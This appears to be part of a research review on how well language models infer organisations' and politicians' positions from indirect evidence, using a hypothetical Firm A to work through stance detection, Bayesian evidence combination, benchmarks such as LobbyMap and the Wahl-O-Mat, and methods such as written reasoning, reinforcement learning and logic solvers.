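| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 63.9% |

Both models were much worse at finding implicit targets than explicit ones. One model also scored seven points lower at judging the stance when the target was implicit, while the other did no worse.

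The stance scores probably understate the difficulty, because the researchers judged a stance only when the model had first found the right target, which excludes posts where it got the subject completely wrong. Li and colleagues also don't explain why the first model's overall stance score, 79.3%, is higher than its score on either kind of target. The discrepancy suggests that they calculated the overall scores differently from the scores for each kind of target.

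These results suggest that an analyst should always name the target. Otherwise, a model might identify licence fees as the target of the chief executive's sentence, correctly report that the author dislikes them, and fail to assess the author's stance on the law.

### When background reading misleads

Giving a model background on the target, to supply what a text leaves unsaid, can make its stance detection less accurate. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B, on three sets of English tweets with 12 targets. Adding Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and adding web search results lowered it in 22.

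The size of the loss varied widely. With Wikipedia text, Llama 3.2 3B lost 12.6 points on tweets about American politicians, while Qwen2.5-32B never lost more than 3.2 points on any dataset. The results were also less uniform on F1 averaged over the labels, which rose in four of the 24 combinations with Wikipedia text, all on the tweets about politicians, which have no neutral label.

Nguyen and Kim's explanation is that models adopt the slant of what they read. They measured the share of tweets for which a model's answer matched the stance the model perceived in the background text, with and without that text. The difference between the two shares is the net adoption rate. If a hostile article raises the share of "against" answers from 40% to 55%, the rate is 15 points. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When models switched to the stance of the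 background text, more of the new answers were wrong than right.

The study also used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the Wikipedia text with a deliberate slant. On the tweets about politicians, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell by 7.3 points with the original text, 18.0 with a version hostile to the politician and 2.4 with a favourable one.

Telling the models to use the information without adopting its stance didn't solve the problem, even when they also reasoned in writing. Training helped more, but 25 of 48 trained versions still did worse with the added text than without it.

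Web search helped GPT-5 name hacking groups in AthenaBench, probably by supplying facts that the model lacked. A Wikipedia article about Donald Trump, by contrast, contains almost no information about the person who wrote a particular tweet. An article about the law's drawbacks would be similarly uninformative about Firm A, though it might push a model towards "opposes". An article about how similar firms have responded would be more useful because it could help set the prior.

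All eight of Nguyen and Kim's models are old, and the effect may be weaker in current ones. Several leading teams in StanceEval 2026 gave their models short descriptions of the target. Two of these teams scored 0.936 and 0.918 on electric cars and the school year, so such descriptions don't prevent a high score. But the rankings don't show whether those teams would have scored higher without the descriptions.

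## Working out an actor's position from several pieces of evidence

To get from stances to Firm A's position, an analyst has to combine several texts. Even if the chief executive's sentence has passed the verbatim check, the analyst still has five questions to answer about it:

1. Does the speaker speak for the organisation?
2. Do the words cover this particular proposition?
3. Is the statement still current?
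4. Is it sincere or tactical?
5. What else would explain it?

InfluenceMap, a think tank that judges how far companies support or obstruct climate policy, has written rules for some of these. Its analysts read websites, executives' statements, submissions to governments and similar documents. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* doesn't count an association's lobbying as a member company's own. Analysts score each association separately, then give the company a second score based on the associations it belongs to. An association affects that score more if the company sits on its board, and less if the company has publicly disagreed with it. Under these rules, the campaign against the licensing law wouldn't change Firm A's own score.

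The rules also show how much a rating depends on the proposition being tested. Analysts rate each piece of evidence from +2 (strongly supporting) to −2 (opposing). General support for a policy gets +1, but support with major conditions that would weaken the policy gets −1. "We back the law" would get +1, while "we back the law if it exempts most of the industry" would get −1. Someone else could reasonably count both statements as support, so an analyst should write down the proposition before reading the evidence.

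To keep its assessments current, InfluenceMap drops evidence more than five years old and gives much weight only to evidence from the last three years. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Wells Fargo, which left the Net Zero Banking Alliance in January 2025. A genuine quotation from its time as a member could mislead a reader today about the bank's current position.

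Sincerity is harder to judge. Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, once listed Shell as an example of poor practice for telling investors that it favoured a move to low-carbon energy while keeping its ties to lobby groups that opposed measures to bring this about. The message alone doesn't show whether it was tactical or whether Shell disagreed with the groups and stayed for other reasons.

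Finally, Firm A's chief executive may have complained about the cost to bargain over the fee, or only because a journalist asked. Conway and colleagues found that companies take more stances on an issue in the month when news coverage or Google searches about it peak. The timing of a statement may therefore reflect the news more than a change in the company's position.

### Putting numbers on Firm A's file

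Let the proposition be "the legislature should pass this law as drafted". A firm that would accept the law only with a lower fee then counts as opposed, although earlier examples treated such a firm as a separate case. The table applies Bayes' rule to three possible positions. All the probabilities below are invented.

| | Supports | Opposes | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
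| Likelihood of the association's lobbying | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the vague statement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product of the three numbers | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Probability given both items | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.322. Opposition is the most probable position, but its probability is only 0.39. An analyst who wrote "Firm A opposes the law" on this evidence would be wrong about six times in ten. The two pieces of evidence favor different positions, since the lobbying is more likely if the firm opposes the law, while a friendly remark about regulation is more likely if the firm supports it.

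This calculation leaves out the chief executive's complaint and the fact that Firm A has never endorsed the law. Suppose that a supporter would stay silent 40% of the time, and that firms in the other two groups would never endorse the law. Suppose also that the complaint has likelihoods of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order of the columns. The probability of opposition then rises to 0.55. If supporters would stay silent 90% of the time instead, it is only 0.49.

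Of the 836 large American companies that Conway and colleagues studied, 211 took no public stance on any of nine major political issues in 17 years. A firm's silence about a law that directly affects its business is probably stronger evidence of its position than silence about abortion or gun control, but it is still weak evidence.

The result also depends on the priors. With priors of 0.6 for opposition, 0.1 for support and 0.3 for no position, the two items in the table give opposition a probability of 0.70. With priors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, they give opposition a probability of 0.14. Two analysts could interpret every document the same way and still reach opposite conclusions, so each should say where their priors came from.

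### Three reports of the same lobbying

Now suppose the analyst finds three news reports of the association's campaign and enters each as a separate item. The likelihoods for lobbying go into the calculation three times. The product for opposition becomes

0.3 × 0.7³ × 0.6 = 0.0617,

compared with 0.0154 for support and 0.0250 for no position. Opposition jumps from 0.39 to 0.60, although the analyst has learned nothing new about Firm A.

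Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the items are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. The general rule for two items is

P(E₁,E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|E₁,H).

Once one newspaper has reported the campaign, a second is about equally likely to report it whatever Firm A thinks. The last factor is then the same for all three hypotheses and cancels out, so the probability of opposition should stay at 0.39.

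Repeats are common in real collections of evidence. Conway and colleagues left out ordinary newspapers, which often reprint news agencies' stories, and began with 74,222 articles and press releases. A program grouped texts with similar wording about the same company and issue and kept the earliest in each group, which left 51,978. A language model later compared summaries of the remaining stories that seemed to contain stances and found another 1,614 duplicates. The program had missed these, presumably because two accounts of one event can use different words.

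Repeated judgements are harder to spot than repeated news. PRI's page about Shell credits its examples to InfluenceMap, so an analyst who cited both organisations would count one assessment twice. Other pieces of evidence overlap only partly. If the association's chairman also attacked the law in a newsletter, the newsletter would add some evidence, but less than a statement from someone outside the campaign.

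Suppose instead that the analyst keeps the original two items and finds a signed letter in which Firm A tells a legislator that it opposes the law. The likelihoods of such a letter are 0.01 if the firm supports the law, 0.5 if it opposes it and 0.02 if it has no position. The small numbers allow for a forgery, or for a manager who wrote without authority. The probability of opposition becomes

0.126 × 0.5 / (0.096 × 0.01 + 0.126 × 0.5 + 0.100 × 0.02) = 0.96.

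One letter shifts the estimate more than three newspaper reports because an opponent is 50 times as likely as a supporter to write it, but less than twice as likely to do the lobbying. The letter also makes the choice of prior less important. The two alternative priors give probabilities of opposition of 0.70 and 0.14 without the letter, and 0.99 and 0.85 with it.

A language model's answer might depend on whether the letter arrives first or last, though it shouldn't. Models rarely changed their first answer when the AthenaBench evidence arrived in stages.

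### Collecting stances from 52,000 articles

Language models can already collect explicit stances on a large scale. Conway and colleagues used them to search their 51,978 stories for cases where a company or its chief executive publicly took a side on one of the nine issues, which include climate change, abortion, guns and the minimum wage. They collected 9,917 stances.

The study, which appeared in November 2026, used models that were already old by then. GPT-3.5 Turbo made a deliberately broad first selection. In a trial on 545 human-labelled articles, the chosen prompt caught 41 of the 45 real stances but also let through 54 articles that contained none. GPT-4o mini then removed articles in which the company wasn't a main actor or the issue wasn't the main subject.

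The researchers read 200 of the final stances and found that seven (3.5%) were not stances on the issue in question. Some were about lawsuits against the company, and in others the company had taken a stance on a different issue. With a sample of 200, the true error rate could be about 2% to 7%, which is still low.

The task is easier than Firm A's case in one important way, because the models mostly had to find stances that companies had already made public. Most of these stances came from press releases, and 73% concerned something the company had done or planned to do in its own business, such as raising wages or cutting emissions.

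They were also hardly tested on telling support from opposition. In a check of 69 articles, GPT-4o mini answered "support" every time. It agreed with each of two human coders about 95% of the time, but a program that always answered "support" would have done the same. In the full collection, between 86% and more than 98% of the stances were on the liberal side, depending on the issue.

Estimates of how many stances the collection missed vary widely. Conway and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 35 prominent examples and found 32 in their data. Some of these matches are loose. For Coca-Cola's 2021 criticism of a Georgia voting law, the matching article is about civil rights groups urging the company to take a stance. For Starbucks's 2013 request that customers not bring guns into its stores, the model's summary describes the company as neutral on gun control.

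A list that other researchers had compiled by hand was a harder test. The collection lacked 14 of the 33 relevant events on that list, all of them joint statements for which the news database had tagged some of the companies and missed others. The researchers' overall estimate that they missed about 9% of stances may therefore be too low for companies that usually speak as part of a group. Firm A's stances would be easy to miss because it speaks through its association.

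### Public stances and lobbying

Conway and colleagues found only a weak link between how much companies spend on lobbying and how many public stances they take, which matters to an analyst hoping to infer what a company lobbies for from its stances. Among companies that did both in a given year, 10% more spending on lobbying went with 0.7% more stances, after allowing for company size, industry and year. The same increase in lobbying went with 3.1% more in political donations. Donations and stances had no clear relationship.

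The researchers conclude that public stances are mostly contributions to a wider debate rather than attempts to change the rules for the company's own business. This fits their other findings that only 3% of stances backed or opposed a policy by appealing to the company's interests, and that the number of stances, unlike donations and lobbying, didn't follow the electoral cycle.

These figures measure how much a company lobbies and how often it speaks publicly, but not which side it lobbied for, so they are no evidence that companies say one thing in public and the opposite in private. The nine issues also exclude most of what companies lobby about, such as taxes and licensing. An analyst can conclude that the number of public statements is a poor guide to lobbying, and should look for the companies' lobbying submissions.

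### Averaging many political texts

Politicians' words match their votes much better. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place short texts on a scale, such as from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). They placed a senator by averaging the scores of 100 tweets, and a party manifesto by averaging the scores of its sentences.

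The best models' results had correlations above 0.90 with four benchmarks: ordinary people's ratings of 899 tweets, the voting records of 98 US senators, experts' coding of 18 British manifestos, and ratings of 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate held in ten languages. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which newer ones have since replaced. Scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

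Averaging works because random errors cancel. If a single score is typically off by σ points, and the errors are independent, the average of n scores is typically off by

σ / √n.

If the errors on individual tweets are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 tweets has a standard error of only 2 points. But averaging can't remove an error that affects every text in the same way. If a model scores each of a senator's tweets 5 points too far to the right, the average will also be 5 points too far to the right.

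A high correlation can hide such an error, because adding 5 points to everybody's score leaves the correlation unchanged. A model can also achieve a high correlation largely by telling Democrats and Republicans apart, which is easy. Le Mens and Gallego checked for this and found that the best models' scores also tracked differences between senators of the same party.

An analyst could use this method for a company that publishes a great deal, but the file on Firm A has only three items, not all of them by the firm. The method would also give only the firm's place on a broad scale. A senator's score of 70 makes some votes more likely than others but doesn't settle how the senator will vote on a particular bill. Le Mens and Gallego warn that such estimates are limited by what the texts contain.

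### From a group to one of its members

Models can also use texts that aren't about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B guess whether people were closer to the Republican or the Democratic party. These people were 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers labelled by the partisan forum where other members had approved of their comments. The models didn't see comments from the two partisan forums.

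The researchers combined the guesses from each person's texts, relying on those in which the model was most confident. Using only texts outside the "politics" category, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, where random guessing would score about 0.5. With single texts, it scored only about 0.62 and 0.61, respectively. F1 was around 0.5 for the model's least confident guesses and above 0.8 for its most confident ones.

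Some of these "non-political" texts are arguably political, since the "health" category includes arguments about abortion and "economics" includes the minimum wage. But the results held up when the researchers used a stricter filter to remove political content. Religion was especially revealing, while sport, music and fashion were less so.

The scores probably overstate how well this would work on the general public. Everyone in the study had declared a party or been active in a partisan forum, and the models had to choose between two parties. Many people support neither, and a model with no third option would assign them a party anyway.

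Even a correct guess about someone's party doesn't establish that person's view on an issue. Suppose a model identifies people's party correctly 80% of the time, and that 75% of one party and 25% of the other favour some policy. If the model assigns a person to the first party, and the two parties are equally large, the probability that the person favours the policy is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

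If 70 out of 100 similar companies oppose licensing laws, a model that answers "opposes" for all of them will be right about 70 and wrong about 30. The model would have learned nothing about any individual company, though its accuracy could look like skill at inferring positions. It would answer "opposes" even for a company that had just endorsed a licensing law.

A group average can help set a prior, but reporting it as a finding about one member is a mistake. Even if there is good evidence that most firms like Firm A oppose such laws, the claim that Firm A opposes this law needs evidence that would have been different if Firm A had disagreed with the others.

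### Scoring companies the way analysts do

InfluenceMap's scores allow a more direct test of whether a model can judge a company's position from documents. In *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2023), Morio and Manning built such a test using more than 10,000 documents from InfluenceMap's LobbyMap platform. For each document, a model has to find the pages relevant to climate policy, identify the policy areas they concern and rate the company's stance on each area on the five-point scale.

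The best system used Longformer, a small model from before the chatbot era. Its F1 for stance ranged from 31.5% to 57.3%, depending on what the researchers counted as correct.

| What counts as correct | Longformer-large | Always "supporting" |
|---|---|---|
| Right stance somewhere in the document | 57.3% | 36.8% |
| Right stance, with credit for overlapping pages | 44.1% | 19.8% |
| Right stance on exactly the right pages | 31.5% | 17.5% |

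The scoring in the top row is too lenient for an analyst's purposes. If a company supports renewable energy but opposes a carbon tax, a model that reversed the two positions would still receive full marks for stance, because both labels occur somewhere in the document. The scoring in the bottom row is harsh, since a model loses credit for a correct stance if it cites one page too many.

A frequent error was to answer "supporting" where InfluenceMap's analysts had found no position or a mixed one. This over-attribution is what one would expect from a system that takes "we welcome sensible regulation" at face value. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because it covers both companies with no view and companies with conflicting views.

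*Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) applies a newer approach to similar data. Its system searches a company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to score. Even when Qwen3 4B, a small open model, received passages that human analysts had chosen, it gave the exact score only 34.5% of the time. It correctly classified the company as supporting, opposing or neither 67.3% of the time.

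The model did almost as well with passages the system had found by itself, scoring 63.6% with the top result and 65.5% with all results. This suggests that interpreting the evidence was a bigger obstacle than finding it. But the published percentages are all multiples of one fifty-fifth, so the test probably had only 55 items. Each figure would then have a standard error of about six points, which is too large to rank the search methods. A stronger model might also interpret the passages much better. Kolli and colleagues recommend using the system to help analysts rather than to replace them.

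### Chatbots on German party positions

Political parties are a good test because some of them have answered the exact question a model is asked. Before German elections, a public agency sends the parties a list of statements and asks whether they agree, disagree or are neutral. It publishes the answers in the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that helps voters compare parties. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) took the 38 statements for the 2025 federal election and asked two chatbots built to inform voters about five parties' positions on them.

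Wahl.Chat, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 with the parties' manifestos and web search, gave a different answer from the party's own in 25% of cases. In most of these differences, either the chatbot or the party gave a neutral answer. The chatbot gave the opposite of the party's answer in 5.5% of cases. The other chatbot, WAHLWEISE, which used a Llama model, differed from the parties in more than half of cases.

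In one of its reversals, Wahl.Chat drew the wrong conclusion from indirect evidence. The FDP, a pro-market party, agreed with the statement that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat noted that the party promoted climate-friendly heating, openness to different technologies and carbon trading, and inferred that it "could be opposed" to such systems.

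Each piece of evidence may be accurate, but together they don't show whether the party wants to allow the alternative. A party can promote clean heating and still want to allow the alternative, and openness to different technologies is, if anything, a reason to allow it. When the researchers asked for a plain yes or no, Wahl.Chat put "No" in front of the same cautious explanation, so a reader who looked only at the first word would have mistaken a guess for the party's position.

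The wording of the question could also change the answer. When asked whether the right-wing AfD was neutral, for or against letting police use facial recognition at railway stations, Wahl.Chat said the party was against it. When asked whether the party agreed or not, the chatbot cited the AfD's call for modern search technology, which "could include" facial recognition, and the researchers counted this as agreement. The chatbot used a different part of the party's programme each time, without weighing one against the other.

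The more recent *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compares a model with experts. The study gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each voter cared about each issue. The model recommended a party to each voter without being told where the parties stood, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

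The researchers then calculated which party was closest to each voter, using party positions from a survey of political scientists. For a voter with position xᵢ on issue i and a party with position zᵢ, the closeness score is

−Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. A score of zero means perfect agreement. Gemini recommended the same party as this formula for just under 70% of voters.

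The 70% figure doesn't measure how many of the parties' positions Gemini had right, because a tiny difference in where two parties stand can change the recommendation when both are almost equally close to a voter. Gemini might also have had the positions right but weighed the issues differently. But the mismatches weren't random. Gemini recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. A voter who saw only one recommendation couldn't notice this pattern.

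### What counts as the right answer

These studies judge models against very different standards. The Wahl-O-Mat uses the party's own answer, LobbyMap uses analysts' scores, and Atkinson and Saproza use experts' impressions. Le Mens and Gallego use voting records for senators and human ratings for tweets and speeches. A model could therefore do well on one standard and badly on another without contradiction.

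A party's own answer is useful because it is dated and addresses the exact proposition. It establishes the party's official position, although the party may have chosen that position to attract voters. Votes are better evidence of what a politician will do, but a senator may vote with the party against his or her own judgement. Firm A's letter nearly settles what the firm will tell the legislature, but it is only one more piece of evidence about what the directors privately believe, and they may disagree with one another.

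Scores by experts or analysts raise a further problem because they are inferences too. A model that matches LobbyMap's scores can apply InfluenceMap's rules to the same documents, but if those documents are misleading, the model and the analysts may agree and both be wrong. InfluenceMap tries to reduce this risk by collecting material that companies didn't write for the public, including submissions to governments that it obtains through freedom of information requests.

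Greenwashing is the practice of misleading people about a company's environmental record. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies and found no dataset of confirmed cases to test models against. Researchers instead test models on related tasks, such as recognising vague commitments, but people often disagree about the right labels even for those. Calamai and colleagues suggest building a dataset from the findings of courts, regulators and investigative journalists.

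With any such collection, researchers can check a model's answer only for actors whose positions eventually became known, through a questionnaire, a vote, a leak or a court case. Actors who never reveal a position may differ from the rest, for instance because more of them don't have one. A model that is right about 90% of the parties in the Wahl-O-Mat could therefore do much worse on companies like Firm A, and nobody could measure how much worse.

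## Methods meant to reduce the failures

The easiest way to change how a model reads Firm A's file is to ask it to reason in writing before it answers. Other methods score the finished explanations, retrain the model or give part of the work to a logic program. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on puzzles, short stories and medical cases, so an analyst has to judge how far each result applies to inferring positions.

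### Asking for written reasoning

When Salimi and colleagues averaged AbductionBench's results over the datasets, written reasoning raised accuracy for four of the eight models, by up to 10.2 points. It made little difference to the other four, and the largest loss was 1.5 points.

The effects on some individual datasets are much larger than these averages. In NeuLR, the model must supply the missing fact in a logical argument. In UniADILR-HGc, it must supply a missing hypothesis in a formal system, and in UNcommonsense, an everyday explanation of an unusual situation. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy of direct answers first, then the accuracy with written reasoning.

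| Model | NeuLR | UniADILR-HGc | UNcommonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 58.7% → 64.7% | 42.7% → 33.3% | 78.7% → 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.7% → 66.0% | 72.0% → 76.0% | 71.3% → 70.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0% → 70.7% | 64.0% → 46.7% | 66.0% → 58.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 52.7% → 66.7% | 14.0% → 14.3% | 74.7% → 63.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0% → 64.0% | 40.0% → 2.7% | 73.3% → 68.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0% → 62.0% | 9.3% → 4.0% | 64.0% → 55.3% |
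| Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% → 68.0% | 13.3% → 8.0% | 48.7% → 47.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 3.3% → 37.3% | 0.7% → 3.3% | 34.7% → 18.7% |

On NeuLR, which requires the model to chain premises together, seven of the eight models improved, and the average gain was 24 points. The Qwen figures are less certain than the rest because those models often failed to complete the runs with written reasoning, and the scores cover only completed runs, which may leave out harder problems. But the two small Gemma models also gained 34 points each.

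Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on UniADILR-HGc when it wrote out its reasoning. Salimi and colleagues cite this as an example of written reasoning hurting open-ended generation, but it is a poor one because the task is tightly constrained and a program accepts only exact matches. The model also fell from 39.3% to 17.3% on ProofWriter, another exact-match task, where two other small models gained more than 35 points. The problem may partly be how Gemma-4-E4B writes its final answer after reasoning.

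UNcommonsense is better evidence than NeuLR for a case like Firm A's, where no chain of rules leads from the documents to the firm's position. With written reasoning, no model improved on UNcommonsense, seven got worse, and the average loss was 6.4 points. Asking for a rationale also usually made abductive verdicts worse in RECV. An analyst shouldn't assume that written reasoning will help.

The drop in accuracy with longer traces was even steeper on inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, where GPT-5.6-Luna was right 85.8% of the time when it wrote three or four steps and 33.3% when it wrote eight. It would be a mistake to stop the model after four steps on this evidence, because models tend to write more about harder problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, however much it writes. If 80% of its two-step traces concern easy problems, their accuracy is

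0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

If only 20% of its eight-step traces do, their accuracy is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%.

These invented figures are close to GPT-5.6-Luna's real ones on short inputs, yet in the example the extra steps do no harm.

Salimi and colleagues found the decline separately in short, medium and long inputs, but grouping by length doesn't control for difficulty, since a short riddle can be harder than a long story. Testing whether longer reasoning causes errors would require giving the same model the same problems and varying how much it reasons. Arthur did roughly this with GPT-OSS-20B, which did better on the hardest items when it reasoned more. Larger reasoning budgets also helped modestly in Elenchos. Neither result suggests that longer reasoning causes errors.

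Solved examples in the prompt can help if they are as hard as the real task. Sun and Saparov added eight to their questions about invented worlds. Examples with trees of the same height as the test question improved strong accuracy and parsimony for the two tallest tree heights, while examples from the simplest worlds made no significant difference. Models sometimes copied names from the examples into their answers. An analyst who includes a solved case about Firm B should check that the model hasn't used Firm B's evidence in its verdict on Firm A.

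### Scoring explanations by explicit criteria

Another approach is to have a program compare finished explanations on qualities like those Harman listed. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues built one such program, IBE-Eval, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024). To answer a two-choice question about causes and effects, IBE-Eval has a model write an explanation for each option as a series of if-then steps, then scores both explanations.

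Suppose the street is wet, and the possible explanations are that it rained or that a bus passed. For rain, the model writes "If it rains, water falls on the street" and "If water falls on the street, the street gets wet". For the bus, it writes that the bus might hit a hydrant, which might then spray water, which would make the street wet. Both arguments reach the conclusion, but the second needs three steps rather than two, introduces a hydrant and uses "might" twice.

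IBE-Eval measures these differences and combines them with weights fitted on a small set of solved examples. The table shows how often each criterion picked the right option across two datasets and three models (GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2). Guessing would score 50%.

| Criterion | What the program measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a logic solver can prove the conclusion from the explanation | 51–55% |
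| Parsimony: depth | Number of rules in the proof | 53–67% |
| Parsimony: drift | Number of nouns that weren't in the question | 57–67% |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" implies its "then", on average | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty | How much the explanation hedges | 56–70% |
| All combined | | 70–77% |

GPT-3.5, acting as a judge of the same explanations, scored 43–63%. People scored 90–100%, although the people were the paper's own authors.

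Consistency was almost useless for identifying the right option because the models could also write a valid argument for the wrong one. A valid argument that Firm A opposes the law is therefore weak evidence, since the model could probably write an equally valid one that it doesn't. Hedging was the best single predictor, which suggests that IBE-Eval partly measures the model's uncertainty rather than the quality of the explanation.

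IBE-Eval also doesn't check facts, so a false explanation can score highest if it is neat. Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training pushes language models towards lovely explanations because people find them compelling. If so, scoring explanations by their elegance could make the problem worse.

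Newer models hardly need IBE-Eval to choose an answer. The models tested in AbductionBench averaged 82.8% without it on e-CARE, one of the two datasets Dalal and colleagues used, compared with IBE-Eval's best score of 74%. Later researchers have used explicit criteria mainly to evaluate and train models. For example, He and colleagues scored rule-finding hypotheses by how many inputs they make predictions for and how much diversity they add. When two hypotheses both fitted the known examples, the higher-scoring one was usually more likely to fit hidden examples too. This advantage tended to shrink as the hidden examples increased from one to four.

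### Training models on abductive problems

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, trained models on abduction using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each artificial problem gave the model a set of rules and a conclusion, and the model had to find the smallest set of assumptions that would explain the conclusion. This training raised average scores on seven maths, coding and science benchmarks by 1.2 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.0 points for one with 32 billion. Training on deduction or induction helped more at both sizes. The seven benchmarks don't test abduction, so the study can't show whether the models became better at it.

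In a study of abduction, He and colleagues trained models to prefer the better of two hypotheses. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most. Its accuracy with three attempts rose from 0.4% to 6.5%, but much of this may come from learning the required format, which it followed 14.9% of the time before training and 97.0% afterwards. The share of its hypotheses that fitted the observations rose only from 0.2% to 2.0%. The test problems were new but came from the same four datasets as the training problems.

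The best evidence on new tasks comes from Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*. They trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 problems from seven datasets, covering both generation and selection. The model writes four answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3.

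The score is the average of correctness, coverage and direction. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Coverage is the share of the observations that the reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the model argues from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and argues back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it does both. Another language model scores coverage and direction. A right answer whose reasoning accounts for two of three observations and argues from the evidence gets (1 + 0.67 + 1)/3 = 0.89, while one that accounts for none and argues from an assumed explanation gets 0.33.

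The researchers then tested the models on 11 tasks that weren't in the training data. Every model improved on every task, by 7.4 points on average, compared with 4.7 points when the researchers rewarded correctness alone.

The largest gain was on the MuSR murder mysteries, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 26.4% to 57.2%. Guessing between the two suspects would score about 50%, so a model that scores 26.4% must often be failing to give a usable answer. The training probably fixed that more than it improved the model's reasoning about the mysteries. All four models started below 27% on this task, and two were still below 50% after training. The average gain on the other ten tasks is about 5.4 points.

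The gains carried over to new fields but were small. The four models improved by 2.3 to 7.0 points on medical exam questions and by 1.0 to 3.8 points on software debugging.

The evidence that abduction itself improved is less clear. The two models that Salimi and colleagues studied most closely gained an average of 6.5 points on the three tasks closest to abduction and 6.2 points on four control tasks that don't require it, so the training may have made them better at answering questions in general. But the choice of training problems mattered, because the same two models lost 0.8 and 1.7 points when the researchers trained them on deduction and general reasoning instead. They also lost 0.4 points each when they learned by imitating written solutions to the abductive problems.

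After the full training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning covered 52.9% of the observations, up from 33.1%, and included more alternatives. Salimi and colleagues warn that this evidence is partly circular, because a language model judged the reasoning both during training and in the test.

Rewarding a model for explaining every observation could also lead it to find meaning in Firm A's statement about "sensible regulation", which probably needs no special explanation. None of the 11 tasks was designed to test whether the trained models abstain when they should.

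### Logic solvers and teams of agents

A logic solver given only the documents in Firm A's file would answer "unknown" when asked whether the firm opposes the law, because the documents neither prove nor refute it. Solvers also answer "unknown" to many easy questions, because people leave common knowledge unstated. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply this missing knowledge.

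One example comes from a children's reading exercise. The text says that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the question is whether this is because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The solver can't reach an answer, so the language model proposes a rule, "if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun", and rates the rule for common sense and relevance. If both ratings are high enough, the solver tries again with the new rule. With two more rules, the solver concludes that white doesn't absorb the sun, so the answer is no.

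The method, called ARGOS, substantially outperformed earlier ones on logic problems from which the researchers had removed some common knowledge. They tested it with Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are now old models. ARGOS isn't suitable for Firm A in this form because it always ends with "true" or "false", and an analyst would want to keep "unknown" as a possible answer. Whenever the solver fails, the language model answers the question five times and ARGOS takes a vote among the answers. The required majority starts at 100% and falls by ten points each round, so one answer eventually passes.

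ARGOS assumes that everybody shares the same common knowledge. In a later paper, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, dropped this assumption. Their method, PACS, samples K different sets of beliefs, L₁ to L_K, that people might hold. If S is the information in the question, PACS estimates the probability of a claim c as

(number of sets L for which S and L together prove c) / K.

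The solver answers "true" if the result is above one half. For Firm A, one set of assumptions might include "companies oppose rules that they call expensive", and another might include "established companies like rules that keep competitors out". The solver could then reach opposite verdicts from the same documents without making a logical error.

Cotnareanu and colleagues report that PACS was more accurate than chain-of-thought and earlier solver-based methods on several benchmarks. But if seven of ten belief sets lead to "Firm A opposes the law", 0.7 is an estimate of the share of people who would draw that conclusion, and most people could be wrong. An analyst could still use a divided vote as a warning that the verdict depends on an assumption the file doesn't contain.

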